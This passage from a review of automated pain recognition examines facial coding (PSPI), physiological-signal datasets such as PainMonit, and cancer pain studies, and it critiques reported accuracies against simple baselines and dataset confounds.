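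A model that always gives the same answer scores poorly on two other measures. The first, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen pain frame a higher score than a randomly chosen no-pain frame, so guessing gives 0.5. Lucey and colleagues reached 0.84 in 2011. *Pain in 3D* (2025) lists 0.86 and 0.87 for two recent video models and 0.93 for another. The second measure, the F1 score, is 0.55 and 0.59 for the same two video models, while always answering "pain" would give 0.29. If a model with an F1 score of 0.59 raised as many false alarms as it missed pain frames, it would miss 41% of the pain frames, and 41% of its alarms would be false.

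Strong expressions are so rare that researchers often merge them. *Facial Expression Analysis Using Decomposed Multiscale Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022) describes a common scheme that puts every score from 6 to 15 into one class. The peak expression of the patient who reached 14 then gets the same label as those of the patients who reached 6, so the test cannot show whether a model distinguishes strong pain expressions from extreme ones.

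### Different faces for the same movement

The PSPI adds up movements as if everyone expressed pain in the same way, differing only in strength. Kunz and colleagues tested this on 126 of the patients in the full study. They recoded all 44 action units for the physiotherapist's tests of the sore arm, which the patients went through twice with a 20-minute break between. They then adjusted the codes for how expressive each person was, so that the results would reflect the kind of expression and not its strength. Finally, they used cluster analysis, a method that groups similar cases, to look for typical combinations of movements.

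Kunz and colleagues found four patterns, plus a group whose faces did not move, which they call "stoic". The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives the highest PSPI that someone could reach by making only the movements in a given pattern.

| Pattern | First round | Second round | Highest possible PSPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed eyes | 39% | 42% | 5 |
| Narrowed eyes, open mouth | 25% | 13% | 5 |
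| Narrowed eyes, wrinkled nose or raised lip | 18% | 24% | 10 |
| Narrowed eyes, lowered brow, closed eyes | 9% | 10% | 11 |
| No visible reaction | 9% | 11% | 0 |

An open mouth adds nothing to the PSPI score, because the formula has no term for it. The groups did not differ detectably in pain ratings, age, sex, medication or years of shoulder pain, though the smallest had only 12 to 14 people, so real differences could have gone unnoticed. A PSPI model would always score the patients with still faces at zero, but there is no evidence here that they hurt less.

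A system could in principle learn each patient's own pattern, but 39% of patients changed group between the two rounds, in no particular direction. Someone who only narrowed their eyes before the break might open their mouth after it.

Kunz and colleagues suggest that clinicians and software look first for narrowed eyes and then for one of the other signs, whose presence would make pain more likely. Narrowed eyes alone are weak evidence because they also occur in anger, happiness and disgust. A broad smile can raise the cheeks to strength 3, which gives a PSPI of 3, a score some researchers treat as clear pain.

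### Pain or just movement?

A model trained on the archive has little chance to learn how pain differs from other expressions. Lucey and colleagues warned that pain is easily confused with sadness, fear and surprise, and that their approach would be of little use with people who move around and show a range of emotions.

In *Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics*, Dai, Broekens and Truong (2019) describe building a pain detector for a physiotherapy robot. They trained a classifier on 3,000 archive frames with a PSPI of 3 or more and 3,000 with a PSPI of 0, using action units from the free program OpenFace. It was 85% accurate, close to published results. When they tried it on themselves with a laptop camera, it classified every facial movement as pain. The no-pain frames in its training data showed still faces, so it had learned to detect movement. Dai and colleagues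 suspect that many published accuracy figures also reflect movement detection.

Dai and colleagues next added thousands of photographs of happy, sad, angry, surprised, frightened, disgusted and neutral faces. A neural network trained on this mixture reached 97% accuracy with one photograph collection, and with another, 99% of the faces it labelled as pain were labelled correctly. When tested on pain faces acted in front of a camera, it classified every one as "no pain", with 90% confidence. All the pain images came from the archive and all the others from the internet, so the network may have learned to tell the two sources apart. To check, the researchers added no-pain frames of the same 25 patients. The network classified those correctly but still missed the acted pain, and the researchers concluded that it had learned how those particular patients look when they are in pain.

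These live trials were informal, and acted pain differs from real pain. But in the ice-water experiment that Prkachin and Hammal describe, software found 11 action units in faked expressions and only six in genuine ones. A network that had learned the general signs of pain should have detected at least some of the exaggerated expressions.

The only model that worked in front of the camera used action units and the emotion photographs. Dai and colleagues then tested it on 2,000 clips of 20 BioVid volunteers. The table shows how often it classified a clip as showing pain when one frame was enough and when five consecutive frames were required.

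| Heat | One frame | Five frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Level 1 | 41.3% | 26.3% |
| Level 2 | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Level 3 | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Level 4 | 56.8% | 38.5% |

The model predicted pain about as often at levels 1 and 2 as at rest. Many of the 20 volunteers kept their eyes closed for most of the session, mostly because they were lying back and waiting. The shoulder patients looked at the camera and closed their eyes only to blink or when in pain, so closed eyes were a sign of pain in their database.

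These results are from 2019, and OpenFace recognised action units with only about 60% accuracy. Newer models have better components, but the 2026 review *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* found that most pain studies still train and test their models on a single dataset. EDi Pain, the clearest recent exception, did far worse among emergency patients than in the archive.

There is less evidence on whether systems can tell pain from emotions. Prkachin and Hammal cite a system by Hammal and Kunz that sorted faces into pain, six emotions and neutral, and was right 84.5% of the time (chance is 12.5%). The pain was real heat pain but the emotions were acted, so the system may have relied partly on the difference between acted and spontaneous faces. *SynPAIN* (2025) offers computer-generated faces showing pain, other expressions and no expression. Its developers computed PSPI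 scores to check that the generated pain faces looked like pain, but this assumes the PSPI is valid and so cannot test it. They also found that FaceReader, a commercial program for coding action units, failed more often on pain faces than on others. They think such programs were trained on too few pain faces.

### EmoPain: watching the back as well as the face

EmoPain comes closer to the daily life of people with chronic pain. Its developers recorded 22 adults with low back pain doing movements that resemble physiotherapy exercises, capturing their faces, sound, body motion and the activity of the muscles along the spine. *Pain Intensity Estimation from Mobile Video Using 2D and 3D Facial Keypoints* (2020) reports that the version released later consists of 18 people with chronic low back pain and 22 healthy people.

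Patients in EmoPain rated their own pain and anxiety, but observers did much of the labelling. According to *Automated Pain Detection from Facial Expressions using FACS* (2018), eight raters judged the pain in the face and four experts marked six kinds of pain-related body behaviour, including guarding (moving stiffly to protect the back) and bracing (leaning on something for support). Protective behaviour accompanied about 70% of the facial expressions of pain. A system that uses only the face misses this evidence, which matters most for people who show little on their faces, such as some cancer patients. Observer scales for people with dementia already include body movement for the same reason. But EmoPain is as small as the archive, and most of its labels likewise describe how much pain someone appeared to be in.

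### The case for facial coding

Prkachin helped design the PSPI, and he and Hammal defend facial coding on the evidence from past research. Prkachin identified the core movements in 1992. A later review of 37 studies found that lowered brows, tightened eyes, a wrinkled nose or raised lip, and an open mouth reliably distinguish painful from painless conditions. This held for laboratory and clinical pain, and for people with and without cognitive impairment. Researchers have found similar movements in newborns and in other species. No body signal is as widely accepted as a measure of pain.

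This is good evidence that faces carry information about pain, but it supports the PSPI less directly. The studies compared conditions, and the average difference between painful and painless moments can be reliable even if one patient in ten shows nothing. The list from the 37 studies includes the open mouth, which the formula omits, and closed eyes, which the formula includes, were a consistent sign only in clinical pain. The evidence also comes from human coders, so software that imitates them has to be tested separately. Prkachin and Hammal acknowledge how little training material such software has had. Programs that detect action units stop improving at about 60 people in the training data, and the archive has 25.

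They also describe the face as a "late signaling system", meaning that pain tends to be significant by the time it shows. On that view, a high score deserves attention, but a low score is no reason to doubt a patient who reports pain. The archive supports the advice about low scores better than the advice about high ones, because it has many patients who hurt without showing it but almost no faces that move for reasons other than pain. It therefore cannot show how often a high score would be a false alarm on a ward.

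## The same sensors in the laboratory and the physiotherapy clinic: PainMonit

BioVid and the shoulder archive differ in the people, the pain, the signals and the labels, so comparing their scores cannot show how well laboratory results carry over to patients. Researchers in Germany and Poland built the public PainMonit dataset to allow a closer comparison. *An Experimental and Clinical Physiological Signal Dataset for Automated Pain Recognition* describes its two parts, recorded in a laboratory in Lübeck and a physiotherapy clinic in Rybnik, Poland. Participants in both wore the same two devices, a wristband and a chest belt that measures breathing and connects to electrodes.

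| | Laboratory | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 healthy volunteers | 49 patients with chronic arm and neck pain |
| Average age | 27 | 42 |
| Source of pain | 10-second bursts of heat on the forearm | A therapist pressing and rubbing the arm and neck for 2 to 3 minutes |
| Pain rating | Slider, moved continuously | Number from 0 to 10, spoken aloud |
| Muscle electrodes | Between neck and shoulder | Forehead |
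| Length of each window | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |

The researchers in Lübeck excluded anyone with acute or chronic pain and anyone who regularly took medicine other than contraceptives. They adjusted the heat for each volunteer, aiming for a pain rating above 90 out of 100 at the strongest level. That level therefore corresponds more closely to felt pain than BioVid's level 4 does. Each volunteer received one painless warm temperature and four painful ones, eight times each, with 20 to 30 seconds of rest between stimuli.

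The Rybnik patients were having fascial therapy, in which a therapist presses on the connective tissue around the muscles with gradually increasing force. It was part of their prescribed treatment, so the researchers could not plan when or how hard the therapist would press. The therapy began after 30 seconds of rest. Patients called out a pain rating whenever they noticed a change in their pain and were able to report it, and a supervisor typed it in. After the treatment, each patient named the rating below which they felt no pain and the rating above which the pain was severe.

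The clinical half therefore records the pain provoked when the therapist presses, not the chronic pain that brought these people to the clinic. The researchers labelled every window from the rest before therapy "no pain", although some people with chronic arm and neck pain probably hurt while sitting still. A model trained on these labels learns to classify patients at rest as pain-free.

### Why 81% in the clinic is a weak result

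The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on each half and scored it with leave-one-subject-out testing. In the laboratory, the best single signal was skin conductance at the fingers, which separated rest from the strongest heat with 91.93% accuracy. This was the best of ten runs, but choosing it added little, since another run reached 91.70%. In the clinic, the best signal was forehead muscle activity, which separated no pain from severe pain with 81.00% accuracy.

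The clinic result is worse than the 11-point difference suggests, because guessing scores higher on the clinic data. The laboratory data contain equal numbers of rest and strongest-heat windows, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The clinic data contain 1,443 no-pain windows and 485 severe ones, so a program that always answers "no pain" scores 75%. Compared with such a program on the same data, the laboratory model makes 84% fewer errors and the clinic model about a quarter fewer.

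An accuracy of 81% also does not show how much severe pain the model detects. It corresponds to about 1,562 correctly classified windows. If these include all the no-pain windows, the model detected only 119 of the 485 severe-pain windows, or 25%. If it produced as many false alarms as missed severe-pain windows, it detected 62%. The 75% baseline is approximate because it pools all patients' windows. Averaging over patients could move it by several points, and the model exceeds it by only six.

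The next table sets the clinic results beside the score of a program that always gives the commonest answer, calculated from the window counts.

| Task | Always the commonest answer | Finger skin conductance | Forehead muscle | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or severe pain | 74.84% | 75.92% | 81.00% | 79.81% |
| No pain or moderate pain | 51.41% | 57.07% | 51.71% | 62.58% |
| No pain or any pain | 58.23% | 58.04% | 54.49% | 64.45% |
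| All three classes | 44.20% | 49.48% | 46.71% | 55.95% |

Finger skin conductance, the best signal in the laboratory, is only one point better at finding severe pain in the clinic than always giving the same answer. Sweating may still carry some information there. A random forest trained on imbalanced data tends to favour the more common class, and an accuracy near the baseline can hide some ability to tell the classes apart. The windows were also only four seconds long, which is short for a signal that takes seconds to respond. Still, the published figures give no good reason to think that the signal that gave 92% in the laboratory would help a physiotherapist recognise severe pain.

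The sensor placement also differed between the two settings, although the devices were the same. Electrodes on the shoulder would have got in the therapist's way, so the Polish researchers moved them to the muscle that lowers the brow (AU4 in facial coding). This sensor, which measured frowning, performed best in the clinic. The laboratory study did not record the brow, and its electrodes between neck and shoulder scored 52.76% even at the strongest heat, which is close to guessing.

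Sensor position matters for skin conductance too. For the strongest heat, the wristband's skin conductance sensor scored 73.48%, against 91.93% for the electrodes on the fingers. A wristband is more practical on a ward because it leaves both of the patient's hands free, but on this evidence it would lose much of the performance that the finger electrodes achieved in the laboratory.

### Pain or the therapist's hands

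Most of the no-pain windows in the clinic come from the rest before therapy. A 30-second rest yields 14 overlapping four-second windows, so two rests from each of the 49 patients would supply 1,372 of the 1,443. Some patients took part only once, so either some rests lasted longer or some no-pain windows come from quiet moments during therapy. The published description is inconsistent on this, since one passage counts ratings below the patient's no-pain threshold as "no pain" and another counts only the rest period.

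A patient at rest sits still and nobody touches them. In the windows labelled as pain, a therapist is pressing on the patient's neck or arm, and the body moves with the pressure. The patient has probably also just spoken, because the researchers kept only therapy windows that contained a rating. A model could therefore tell pain from rest by detecting touch, movement or speech instead of pain.

The laboratory data include a check against this kind of error, a warm temperature that feels different from rest but does not hurt. The model distinguished this warmth from rest only 55% of the time with finger skin conductance, so it was not simply detecting that the heating block had become warmer. An equivalent check in the clinic would be a few minutes of light, painless massage, but the clinic recordings include none.

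The results for moderate pain give some indirect evidence, partly in favour of the forehead muscle. Windows with moderate pain contain the same touching and talking as windows with severe pain. If the forehead model were detecting the therapist's hands, it should also separate moderate pain from rest, but it scored 51.71%, no better than always giving the same answer. Its lead at severe pain is therefore more likely to come from a real frown, although the therapist may also have pressed harder and moved the patient more at those moments.

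The evidence is less favourable for the other signals. Pulse, breathing and finger skin conductance each separated moderate pain from rest about six to eight points better than always giving the same answer, and all signals together did so eleven points better. Either pain or the therapist's touch could explain these gains. Comparing windows of moderate and severe pain would be more informative, because the therapist is at work in both, but the published results do not include that comparison.

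### Two separate models are not a transfer test

The researchers trained and tested one model on volunteers and another on patients, so the two scores don't show what happens when a pain recognition system moves from the laboratory to the clinic. The people, the cause of pain, the position of the muscle electrodes, the length of the windows and the labels all changed at once, so the difference between the scores cannot be traced to any one of them.

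In a real transfer test, researchers would train a model on the Lübeck volunteers and run it unchanged on the Rybnik patients. They could use only the signals recorded at both sites, which are breathing, finger skin conductance, and the wristband's pulse and skin conductance. They would have to cut both sets of recordings into windows of the same length and train on the volunteers' slider ratings, since the clinic has no temperatures. They would then compare the model's score with that of a model trained on other patients and with the 75% achieved by always giving the same answer.

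The PainMonit researchers invite others to do this. They expect that moving a model between the halves will not need advanced adaptation methods, because the devices are the same. But all the published PainMonit scores that Hihn and colleagues list come from the laboratory half, as does their own.

The nearest evidence, from Ricken and colleagues, suggests that using the same devices is not enough. Their models lost 13 to 16 points when they moved from brief to one-minute pain, although the laboratory and electrodes stayed the same. In an earlier attempt described by Hihn and colleagues, Ricken's group classified only the part of each long recording that most resembled brief pain. For skin conductance under heat, this raised accuracy from 53.2% to 59.6%, where guessing gives about 50%.

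*Comparison of Feature Extraction Methods for Physiological Signals for Heat-Based Pain Recognition* justifies using heat on the grounds that it shares mechanisms with pain after surgery and that the same factors shape a person's response to both. This suggests that transfer should work. The similarity may hold for how pain feels, but a model receives only measurements of sweat, pulse, breathing and muscle tension. These could differ even between pains that share a mechanism, because heat starts abruptly and a therapist's pressure builds up slowly.

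### The case for the patient's own report

In the laboratory half of PainMonit, each moment is labelled with both the temperature of the heating block and the participant's rating on a slider. The researchers call the temperature labels objective and the ratings subjective, and they report that training on the ratings may improve performance. If it does, body signals follow the ratings more closely than the temperature, which is some evidence that the ratings carry information about pain.

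The main argument for self-report is that only the patient can feel the pain. Ding, Liu and Zhang (2026) take this view in *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*, even as they build a system that reads the pulse. They write that body signals provide information related to pain, but the patient's report identifies the state the person is in.

There is also a practical argument for using the patient's own pain score, since the alternative is usually someone else's. IASP's *Making sense of pain assessment after surgery* warns that physicians tend to rate patients' pain lower than the patients do. For *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, researchers filmed patients, and physicians gave 37% of them a much lower score than the patients had given themselves, and 19% a much higher one. The physicians' scores tended to be lower for younger and less ill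 patients.

These studies measure disagreement between physicians and patients, which is the physicians' error only if the patients were right. But they suggest what happens when the patient's rating is no longer treated as authoritative. Johannessen (2019) did fieldwork in a Norwegian emergency service where nurses were told to combine the patient's rating with their own assessment, but relied almost entirely on their own.

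### How ratings go wrong

A pain rating depends on what the person takes the ends of the scale to mean. University of Technology Sydney's *Why rating your pain out of 10 is tricky* (2025) describes a pain scientist's five-year-old daughter who arrived at an emergency department with a broken arm. A nurse asked her to rate the pain from 0 to 10. When the nurse explained that ten was the worst pain she could imagine, the girl was even more puzzled. Adults have similar trouble. In *Perspectives of Patients and Providers on Chronic Pain Assessment in Neurofibromatosis*, a study of people with a genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves, one patient complained that "everyone has a different view of what an 8 is". Others did not know how to give one number when several parts of their body hurt by different amounts.

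In PainMonit's laboratory half, the researchers divide each volunteer's slider ratings by that volunteer's highest one, so a worst burst rated 40 out of 100 falls in the same top class as one rated 95. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but also real differences in pain. The clinic's method is better in this respect because the patients decide where severe pain begins. If one patient sets the threshold at 5 and another at 8, a rating of 6 counts as severe for the first and moderate for the second.

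A patient's pain rating can also depend on who is asking. In *Palliative medicine physicians’ experiences using the Numeric Rating Scale for pain assessment*, doctors who treat advanced cancer report that patients sometimes give different numbers to staff of different professions. They also describe a now-abandoned rule that anyone who rated their pain 3 or higher should receive pain relief. Under such a rule, a patient may say "4" to ask for a drug or "2" to decline one. The doctors now often ask directly whether the patient wants relief and whether the pain is acceptable.

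Other evidence supports the view that a pain rating leaves out much of what patients try to communicate. Collins, Renedo and Marston (2020), in *Communicating and understanding pain*, studied people with sickle cell disorder, an inherited blood disease that causes attacks of severe pain. They found that communicating pain involves complicated dealings with staff and family, which a rating doesn't record. An orthopaedic surgeon quoted in ACEP Now, an American magazine for emergency physicians, considers the number probably less important than where the pain is, when it began and what the patient can do to change it.

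Hospitals also collect pain ratings for their own purposes. A doctor recalls in KFF Health News that US hospitals had to assess pain regularly if they wanted federal money, and the rating became a box that staff had to fill in. The palliative physicians admit that when a patient rated the pain 9 or 10 but did not seem to be suffering, they sometimes added a comment or left the rating out. A model trained on records edited this way would learn partly from the doctors' opinions of the pain, even though the ratings are supposed to be the patients' own.

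The PainMonit paper also lists catastrophising, the habit of dwelling on pain and expecting the worst, as a possible source of bias in the ratings, and suggests rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range. If a frightened patient feels ordinary pain and calls it an 8, the rating is distorted. But if the fear makes the pain worse, which fits a definition of pain as partly emotional, 8 is a correct report and rescaling would lose information.

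There are also too few clinic ratings. Patients spoke only when they noticed a change and could report it, so long stretches of therapy have no label, and the researchers discarded those windows. The remaining windows are not a random sample. A patient may also say nothing during the worst few seconds and report the pain only when the pressure eases, so the high rating is assigned to a window in which the pain is already fading.

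These problems are a reason to check a rating against other evidence, as *What's the score in pain assessment?* argues. It accepts self-report as the primary source of information about pain but calls it an overstatement to treat self-report as a gold standard, meaning a score that must be right whenever other estimates conflict with it. Its example is a six-year-old sweating, rigid and groaning a few hours after a major operation. If that child gave a low number, few nurses would rely on it alone.

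### How a machine could be more objective than its labels

*Comparison of Feature Extraction Methods* calls for an "objective, continuous and automatised pain measurement", as papers on automated pain recognition often do. The call for objectivity is puzzling when researchers score the machine against the patient's report. If the patient says 7 and the machine shows 4, the 4 counts as an error. A machine with a perfect score would therefore repeat the patient's numbers, including any distortions in them.

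Part of the puzzle is solved if "objective" means only that the result does not depend on who asks for it. A sensor gives a nurse and a surgeon the same reading, while a patient may give them different answers. But a bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too much is also objective in this sense, so consistency does not show that a reading is correct.

A model can even be more accurate than the labels it learned from. If patients' ratings are sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low, at random, a model trained on thousands of ratings averages these errors out, and its estimate for a new patient may be closer to the truth than the patient's own rating. But it cannot average out errors that most people share. If patients generally underreport their pain during therapy, the model learns to underestimate it.

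A test against a model's own labels cannot show that the model is more accurate than those labels. Researchers need independent evidence, such as whether the model's score is better than the patient's own at predicting who will still want pain relief an hour later. The laboratory half of PainMonit allows a limited test of this kind, because the temperature provides a check that depends on neither the volunteer nor the model.

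Disagreements between patients' pain ratings and physiological measurements are hard to interpret. *The utility of pain scale to assess verifiable vs non-verifiable pain* cites studies in emergency departments and ambulances that found no association between patients' pain scores and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. This finding fits equally well with patients' scores being unreliable and with pulse and blood pressure being poor measures of pain. If the vital signs are the problem, a machine that relies on them would produce objective readings that are a poor guide to pain.

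### Models fitted to one person

If people differ so much in how they feel, show and rate pain, it makes sense to fit the model to the individual. Hihn and colleagues tested their personalised method, which compares new recordings with a few labelled ones from the same person, on the laboratory half of PainMonit. Accuracy in distinguishing no pain from the strongest heat rose from 90.47% to 91.25%, a small gain given that the standard deviation between volunteers was about nine points. An ordinary random forest had already reached 93.62% without any recordings from the test person, using the best set of 15 features its developers found.

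On BioVid's harder five-class task, nearly every volunteer benefited. The benefit was smallest with one clip per class, because one unusual recording then represents the whole class, and more volunteers benefited with five or more. For a patient, that would mean at least five recordings at each level of pain, including severe pain.

Collecting those recordings could do harm. The Rybnik researchers asked about the threshold for severe pain only after the therapy, because pressing hard enough to find it beforehand might have damaged tissue that was not ready. To record severe pain, a hospital would have to cause it or wait for it, then ask the patient for a rating. This is feasible with a patient who has a sore neck and can speak, but such patients need automated pain recognition least.

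Hihn and colleagues describe several methods that don't need pain labels from the new person. Sharafi and colleagues' method needs only a short video of the person's neutral face to generate artificial pictures of that person in pain. ATLAS takes unlabelled body signals from the new person and adjusts the older data to resemble them. On BioVid, it came within about two percentage points of models that had labels. Thiam and colleagues trained only on the volunteers whose faces moved most like the new person's, which improved accuracy by 1.1 points on one set of recordings and 0.2 points on another.

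Researchers developed these methods on people who could confirm the result, and because they controlled the heat, they also knew when a volunteer was free of pain. A short neutral video is easy to record with a healthy student, but a nursing home resident with painful joints may have no painless moment to film. If the resident hurts during the neutral video, the system treats that level of pain as zero and reports only pain above it. The labels for PainMonit's rest periods are likewise correct only if the person is free of pain at rest.

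People who can expect to lose their speech, such as those diagnosed with early dementia, could in principle record and rate their own pain while they are still able to. Nobody knows whether a personalised model trained on those recordings would still work years later, after age, drugs and the disease have changed their bodies and faces. For other patients who cannot speak, a nurse or relative would have to rate the pain, and the model would learn that observer's opinion of it.

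## Chronic pain: the US cancer study and attempts with body signals

The PainMonit patients in Rybnik had chronic pain, but the sensors recorded their responses when a therapist pressed on a sore neck. Most chronic pain has no such trigger and is present while a person cooks, sits or tries to sleep. In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute started a study of people with this kind of pain. *Intelligent Sight and Sound* (Ordun, Cha and colleagues, 2022) describes the study's first 29 patients and presents their recordings as the first dataset of chronic cancer pain.

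### Videos from home

All 29 patients were adults in treatment for a cancer or tumour. The researchers asked them to check in three times a week for three months, usually from home on a phone or computer, and paid them $15 for each week they did so. A check-in took about three minutes. Patients first answered nine questions. They rated their current pain from 0 to 10 and said whether they had had cancer pain for more than three months. The other seven questions were about how much pain was interfering with things such as sleep, mood, walking and work.

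The patient then filmed two short videos, one reading a passage from a children's book and one responding to the request "Please describe how you feel right now." The app blurred the patient's own picture on the screen so that they would not adjust their expression. Ordun and colleagues analysed the second type of video. These 509 videos averaged 37 seconds and contained 189,999 frames in total.

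No observer coded the faces. The researchers wanted to predict what patients reported, for much the same reasons that favour self-report in PainMonit, and they doubted that the usual facial signs of pain would appear. Their doubt came partly from a 1995 study in which D. J. Wilkie filmed 43 outpatients with lung cancer at home. According to Ordun and colleagues, these patients had subdued expressions, and they grimaced and clenched their teeth less often than people in acute pain. Such faces would get a PSPI score near zero. The patients may have been hurting without showing it, or they may have hurt little during filming. It is impossible to tell which from the video without pain ratings from the same minutes.

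### One label for three months

When patients joined, they rated the worst pain they had felt in the past 30 days from 0 to 10. The researchers sorted the ratings into none (0), low (1–3), moderate (4–6) and severe (7–10), and recruited by this level as well as by sex and skin tone. Each patient's level then became the fixed reference label for every video they sent.

A woman whose worst pain in the month before joining was 8 might improve with radiotherapy and film herself two months later, on a day when she rates her pain 1. Every frame of that video would still be labelled "severe". If her face is relaxed because she feels fine, a model that answers "no pain" would be marked wrong. If a man joined without pain and developed it in the second month, a model that detected his pain would also be marked wrong.

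Each video lasts half a minute, but its label covers pain over a month that ended before the first video was recorded. A model can predict the label from the video only if people who have recently had bad pain look different even when they aren't hurting. This may be partly true, since they may look tired or ill, but those signs don't show whether someone is in pain now.

Because the label is fixed, the dataset is also effectively much smaller than its 189,999 frames, which have only 29 labels. Another thousand frames of the same man show the model more of his face but nothing new about how pain looks. The frames are unevenly distributed too, with 40% coming from just two men, one without pain and one with severe pain.

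Patients rated their current pain at every check-in, a minute or two before filming. Those ratings would have been a better label, but the researchers used them as an input to some of the models and kept the monthly label as the target.

### What the first models could predict

The researchers trained their models on 26 or 27 patients and tested them on the remaining two or three, repeating this until they had tested every patient once. This is a stricter test than many facial studies use. Each patient's score was the share of their frames (or four-second pieces of sound) that the model classified correctly, and the researchers averaged these scores over patients. The table gives the results for "pain" or "no pain". The last two rows show the results of simple rules that use no recordings, calculated for this report from the published list of patients.

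| What the model used | 13 no-pain patients | 16 pain patients | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face images | 51.3% | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| Landmarks (468 points on the face) | 47.9% | 28.7% | 37.3% |
| Voice | 64.5% | 30.3% | 45.6% |
| Face images and landmarks | 30.4% | 68.3% | 51.3% |
| Patients' own answers | 70.6% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Face images, landmarks and answers | 58.2% | 71.7% | 65.7% |
| Always "pain" | 0% | 100% | 55.2% |
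| "Pain" for women, "no pain" for men | 84.6% | 43.8% | 62.1% |

Face images alone gave an accuracy 1.6 percentage points higher than always answering "pain", a difference equivalent to half a patient. Across all four pain levels, their accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 44.8% from always answering "none". The model recognised severe pain in only 21% of the frames from patients who had it.

The rule based on sex works because 7 of the 9 women had pain and 11 of the 13 patients without pain were men. It beats every model that did not use the patients' answers. The models that did use them also received the patient's sex, skin type and the time of day, so some of their success may come from who the patients were. A network that analyzes images of faces can also detect sex from them.

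Adding facial information to the patients' answers raised accuracy from 65.0% to 65.7%. With 29 patients, that gain is equivalent to a fifth of one patient, and luck alone can typically move a score by about nine points, so this evidence doesn't show that the combined model is better than the answers alone. One patient in severe pain never answered the questions, and the researchers entered zeros for her. The model that used only the answers was almost entirely wrong about her, which lowered its accuracy by about two points.

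The patients' own answers did no better than 65%, which is odd because one of them was a rating of current pain. The groups were based on pain over a month, while that rating covered only the moment, which probably explains much of the result. If what patients say about their pain today often fails to identify their group, we should not expect a picture of their face to do so.

The model based on facial landmarks scored well below chance, which can happen with so few people. If a model links face shape to a label, it gives a new patient the label of whoever they resemble, and with 29 patients several bad matches are enough to pull the average down. The results for individual patients fit this explanation. The face model was right on at least three quarters of the frames for 13 patients and on fewer than a quarter for 6, so for many patients it gave nearly the same answer throughout, as it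 would if it were classifying the person rather than their pain at that moment.

Some of the difficulty came from filming at home, where patients sat in glare or in dark rooms, mumbled, or wore masks because of Covid-19. A system for home use would have to cope with these conditions. Ordun and colleagues call their models simple baselines and conclude from the results that current methods fall far short of what the task requires.

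The National Cancer Institute enrolled 83 of a planned 112 patients, according to the study's registry entry, *Machine Learning to Analyze Facial Imaging, Voice and Spoken Language*. The institute completed the study in March 2024 but appears to have published no final results on pain recognition.

A later paper, *A Generative Approach for Image Registration of Visible-Thermal (VT) Cancer Faces* (Ordun, Cha and colleagues, 2023), does use the recordings of 44 patients, filmed in the clinic with an ordinary camera and a heat-sensing one. Heat in the face can reveal changes in blood flow that an ordinary camera misses, and earlier work had found warm patterns around the eyes at the start of a migraine. The 2023 paper is about aligning the two kinds of image and generating artificial heat images, and it does not test pain recognition. None of the ten patients set aside for testing had moderate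 pain, so that group could not be used to test recognition of all four pain levels.

### A 94% classifier for cancer patients

Cascella, Cutugno and colleagues (2024), a group in Naples, report far higher figures. In *AI-based cancer pain assessment through speech emotion recognition and video facial expressions classification*, they describe their earlier classifier as 94% accurate at telling pain from no pain, with an area under the curve of 0.98, and attribute this to analysing videos of people with cancer pain. However, the 94% does not come from cancer patients, so it does not show that the American study's method failed.

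The Naples group trained and tested the classifier on two public collections, the UNBC-McMaster archive of people moving a sore shoulder and the Delaware Pain Database. For the Delaware database, 240 people posed a neutral face and then the faces they would make in five painful situations. OpenFace measured 17 action units in each image, and a small neural network used them to classify the image as "pain" or "no pain". The researchers kept back a fifth of the data, and the 94% score is for images from these same collections.

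The labels are therefore easier to match than the American ones. In the posed photographs, "pain" means that someone was trying to look in pain, which produces the kind of expression that Wilkie's patients seldom showed. In the archive, it means that certain facial muscles moved. Both labels describe the face at the moment of the picture, while the American label describes what the patient remembered about the previous month.

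The way the researchers divided the images may also have inflated the score. They state that no person appeared in more than one part of the data, but they also describe combining all the images and splitting them with a standard shuffling function. Shuffling by image would normally put pictures of the same person in more than one part, which tends to raise scores.

The classifier's scores may also depend on the mixture of images. Its accuracy was 94%, its precision (the share of its "pain" answers that were correct) 95% and its sensitivity 97%. Together, these figures imply that about 69% of the test images showed pain, which is also the accuracy it would have reached by always answering "pain". In the shoulder archive, fewer than one frame in five shows pain, so many of the pain images must have been posed, unless the researchers dropped most of the archive's no-pain frames. If most pain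 images were posed photographs and most no-pain images came from the archive, the network could have scored well by separating people who were posing from shoulder patients. Dai and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut when they mixed the archive with photographs from the internet.

The group then ran the classifier on two-minute interviews with cancer patients and displayed its output for each frame on a timeline. They did not publish a comparison of this output with the patients' own ratings, so there is no accuracy figure for cancer patients. The patients are also talking in the interviews, unlike the people in the training images. Speech causes parted lips and a dropped jaw, which are two of the classifier's 17 inputs.

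In the 2024 paper, Cascella and colleagues added a second model that classifies emotion from the voice. It was 84% accurate on recordings of six actors who spoke 14 sentences in different emotional tones. They applied the two models together to two patients, a woman who was pain-free that day and a man with prostate cancer in his bones who rated his pain 8. This illustrates how such a system would work, but two patients are too few to show that it does. The parent study, listed by the National Cancer Institute, Naples, as *Pain ASsessment in CAncer Patients by Machine LEarning (PASCALE)*, was still recruiting in July 2025, with 40 patients planned.

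Recordings of cancer patients remain so scarce that some groups do without them. Uejima, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Estimation of Numerical Rating Scale (NRS) Scores*, tested a system meant for cancer care on 60 faces of children and old people that an image generator had drawn. Each face's label was the pain score in the prompt given to the generator, for instance "severe agonizing pain, corresponding to NRS 8". A pharmacist removed the images that did not look right. The system's estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with these labels, which measures how closely the estimates match the generator's depiction of pain. Uejima and colleagues state that the scores do not represent clinical pain.

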